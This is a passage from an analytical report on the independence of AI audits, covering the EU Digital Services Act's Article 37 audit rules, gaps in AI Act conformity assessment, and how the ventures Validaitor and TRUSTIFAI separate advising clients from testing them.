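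Repeating the measurements would be harder with AI. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, a presentation from the German testing venture TÜV AI.Lab (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), lists a shortage of standard test methods and metrics among the main difficulties of auditing AI. It adds that testers have few statistics from past cases, and that developers may change a system often and substantially. A second team could still recalculate a loan-scoring system's error rates using the same version and test cases. It would have more trouble checking a general verdict that the system is "fair", unless the auditor had stated exactly what that meant.

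The Gujarat plants' audit reports also went to a regulator, whereas a company that orders a voluntary audit of its AI can keep an unwelcome result private.

The EU has taken a middle course with the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, these companies must commission an independent audit at least once a year and pay for it themselves. The rules then deal with most of the other threats:

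- The auditor checks compliance with a set of duties fixed by law, so the company cannot leave out an awkward one.
- The company has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.
- The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- The fee may not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not serve for more than ten years in a row.

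The company also has to publish the report, apart from confidential passages. But it still chooses the auditor, so the rules don't apply the main lesson from Gujarat. If the same waiting period applied to the check-up, CPC and Trusted AI would have to wait a year after finishing their work on the use case before doing it, and turn down related consulting work for a year afterwards.

These audits now matter for the AI Act as well, because the Digital Omnibus makes them part of the first check on an AI system built into one of these large platforms or search engines. An auditor under Article 37 has a legal right to the inside access that Krafft and his colleagues lacked when they studied Google.

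Even a fully independent assessor can miss problems if the procedure is too narrow. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body, compared the assessment procedures for different regulated products. Several did not require the assessor to audit the manufacturer's quality management, although this audit is central to the AI Act's procedures. The EU closed much of this gap in the Digital Omnibus, which appeared a week after their article and requires the audit for AI in these products too.

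Their study also shows that some risky software may never reach an outside assessor. Their example is custom-made medical software whose errors could kill a patient. Device law does not generally require an outside assessment of such software, so the software does not count as high-risk under the AI Act's rules for products.

### Two similar ventures

Validaitor in Karlsruhe and TRUSTIFAI in Linz also grew out of university research, and they have organised the relationship between helping and testing differently.

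| | Owners | Service | Advice and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validaitor | The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and other investors | Software for managing AI risks, automated tests and simulated attacks | Combined on one platform |
| TRUSTIFAI | A joint venture involving TÜV Austria and a research centre in Hagenberg | Makes TÜV Austria's auditing expertise more widely available | TÜV Austria's own auditors carried out the audits described in its white paper |

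KIT (2025) announced that it was taking a stake in Validaitor, which makes the company a spin-off in the strict sense. Nobody has documented that Trusted AI is a spin-off in this sense. Validaitor's other investors include the security firm Bitdefender and the venture arm of the energy company EnBW. KIT said that Validaitor had an advantage over other providers because it combined testing tools with tools for implementing the rules, and Validaitor's founder said that this could cut the cost of certification by up to 80%. The combination may be very useful for a company preparing for an assessment, but a good result would not be independent if Validaitor had also helped the company implement the requirements.

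TRUSTIFAI is closer to an inspection business. TÜV Austria began developing its audit catalogue in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and the joint venture followed in 2023. The auditors want a precise statistical description of where a system will operate, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting. Under these rules, a client has less room to narrow the scope or supply convenient test data.

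The catalogue does not determine who should apply it. Schweighofer and colleagues were writing about their own method, and one of them, Thomas Doms, is affiliated with both TRUSTIFAI and TÜV Austria. That is not improper, but it shows that two separate companies can still share people. To rule out self-review, the companies would have to ensure that nobody who prepared a client for an audit also helped decide whether to certify that client.
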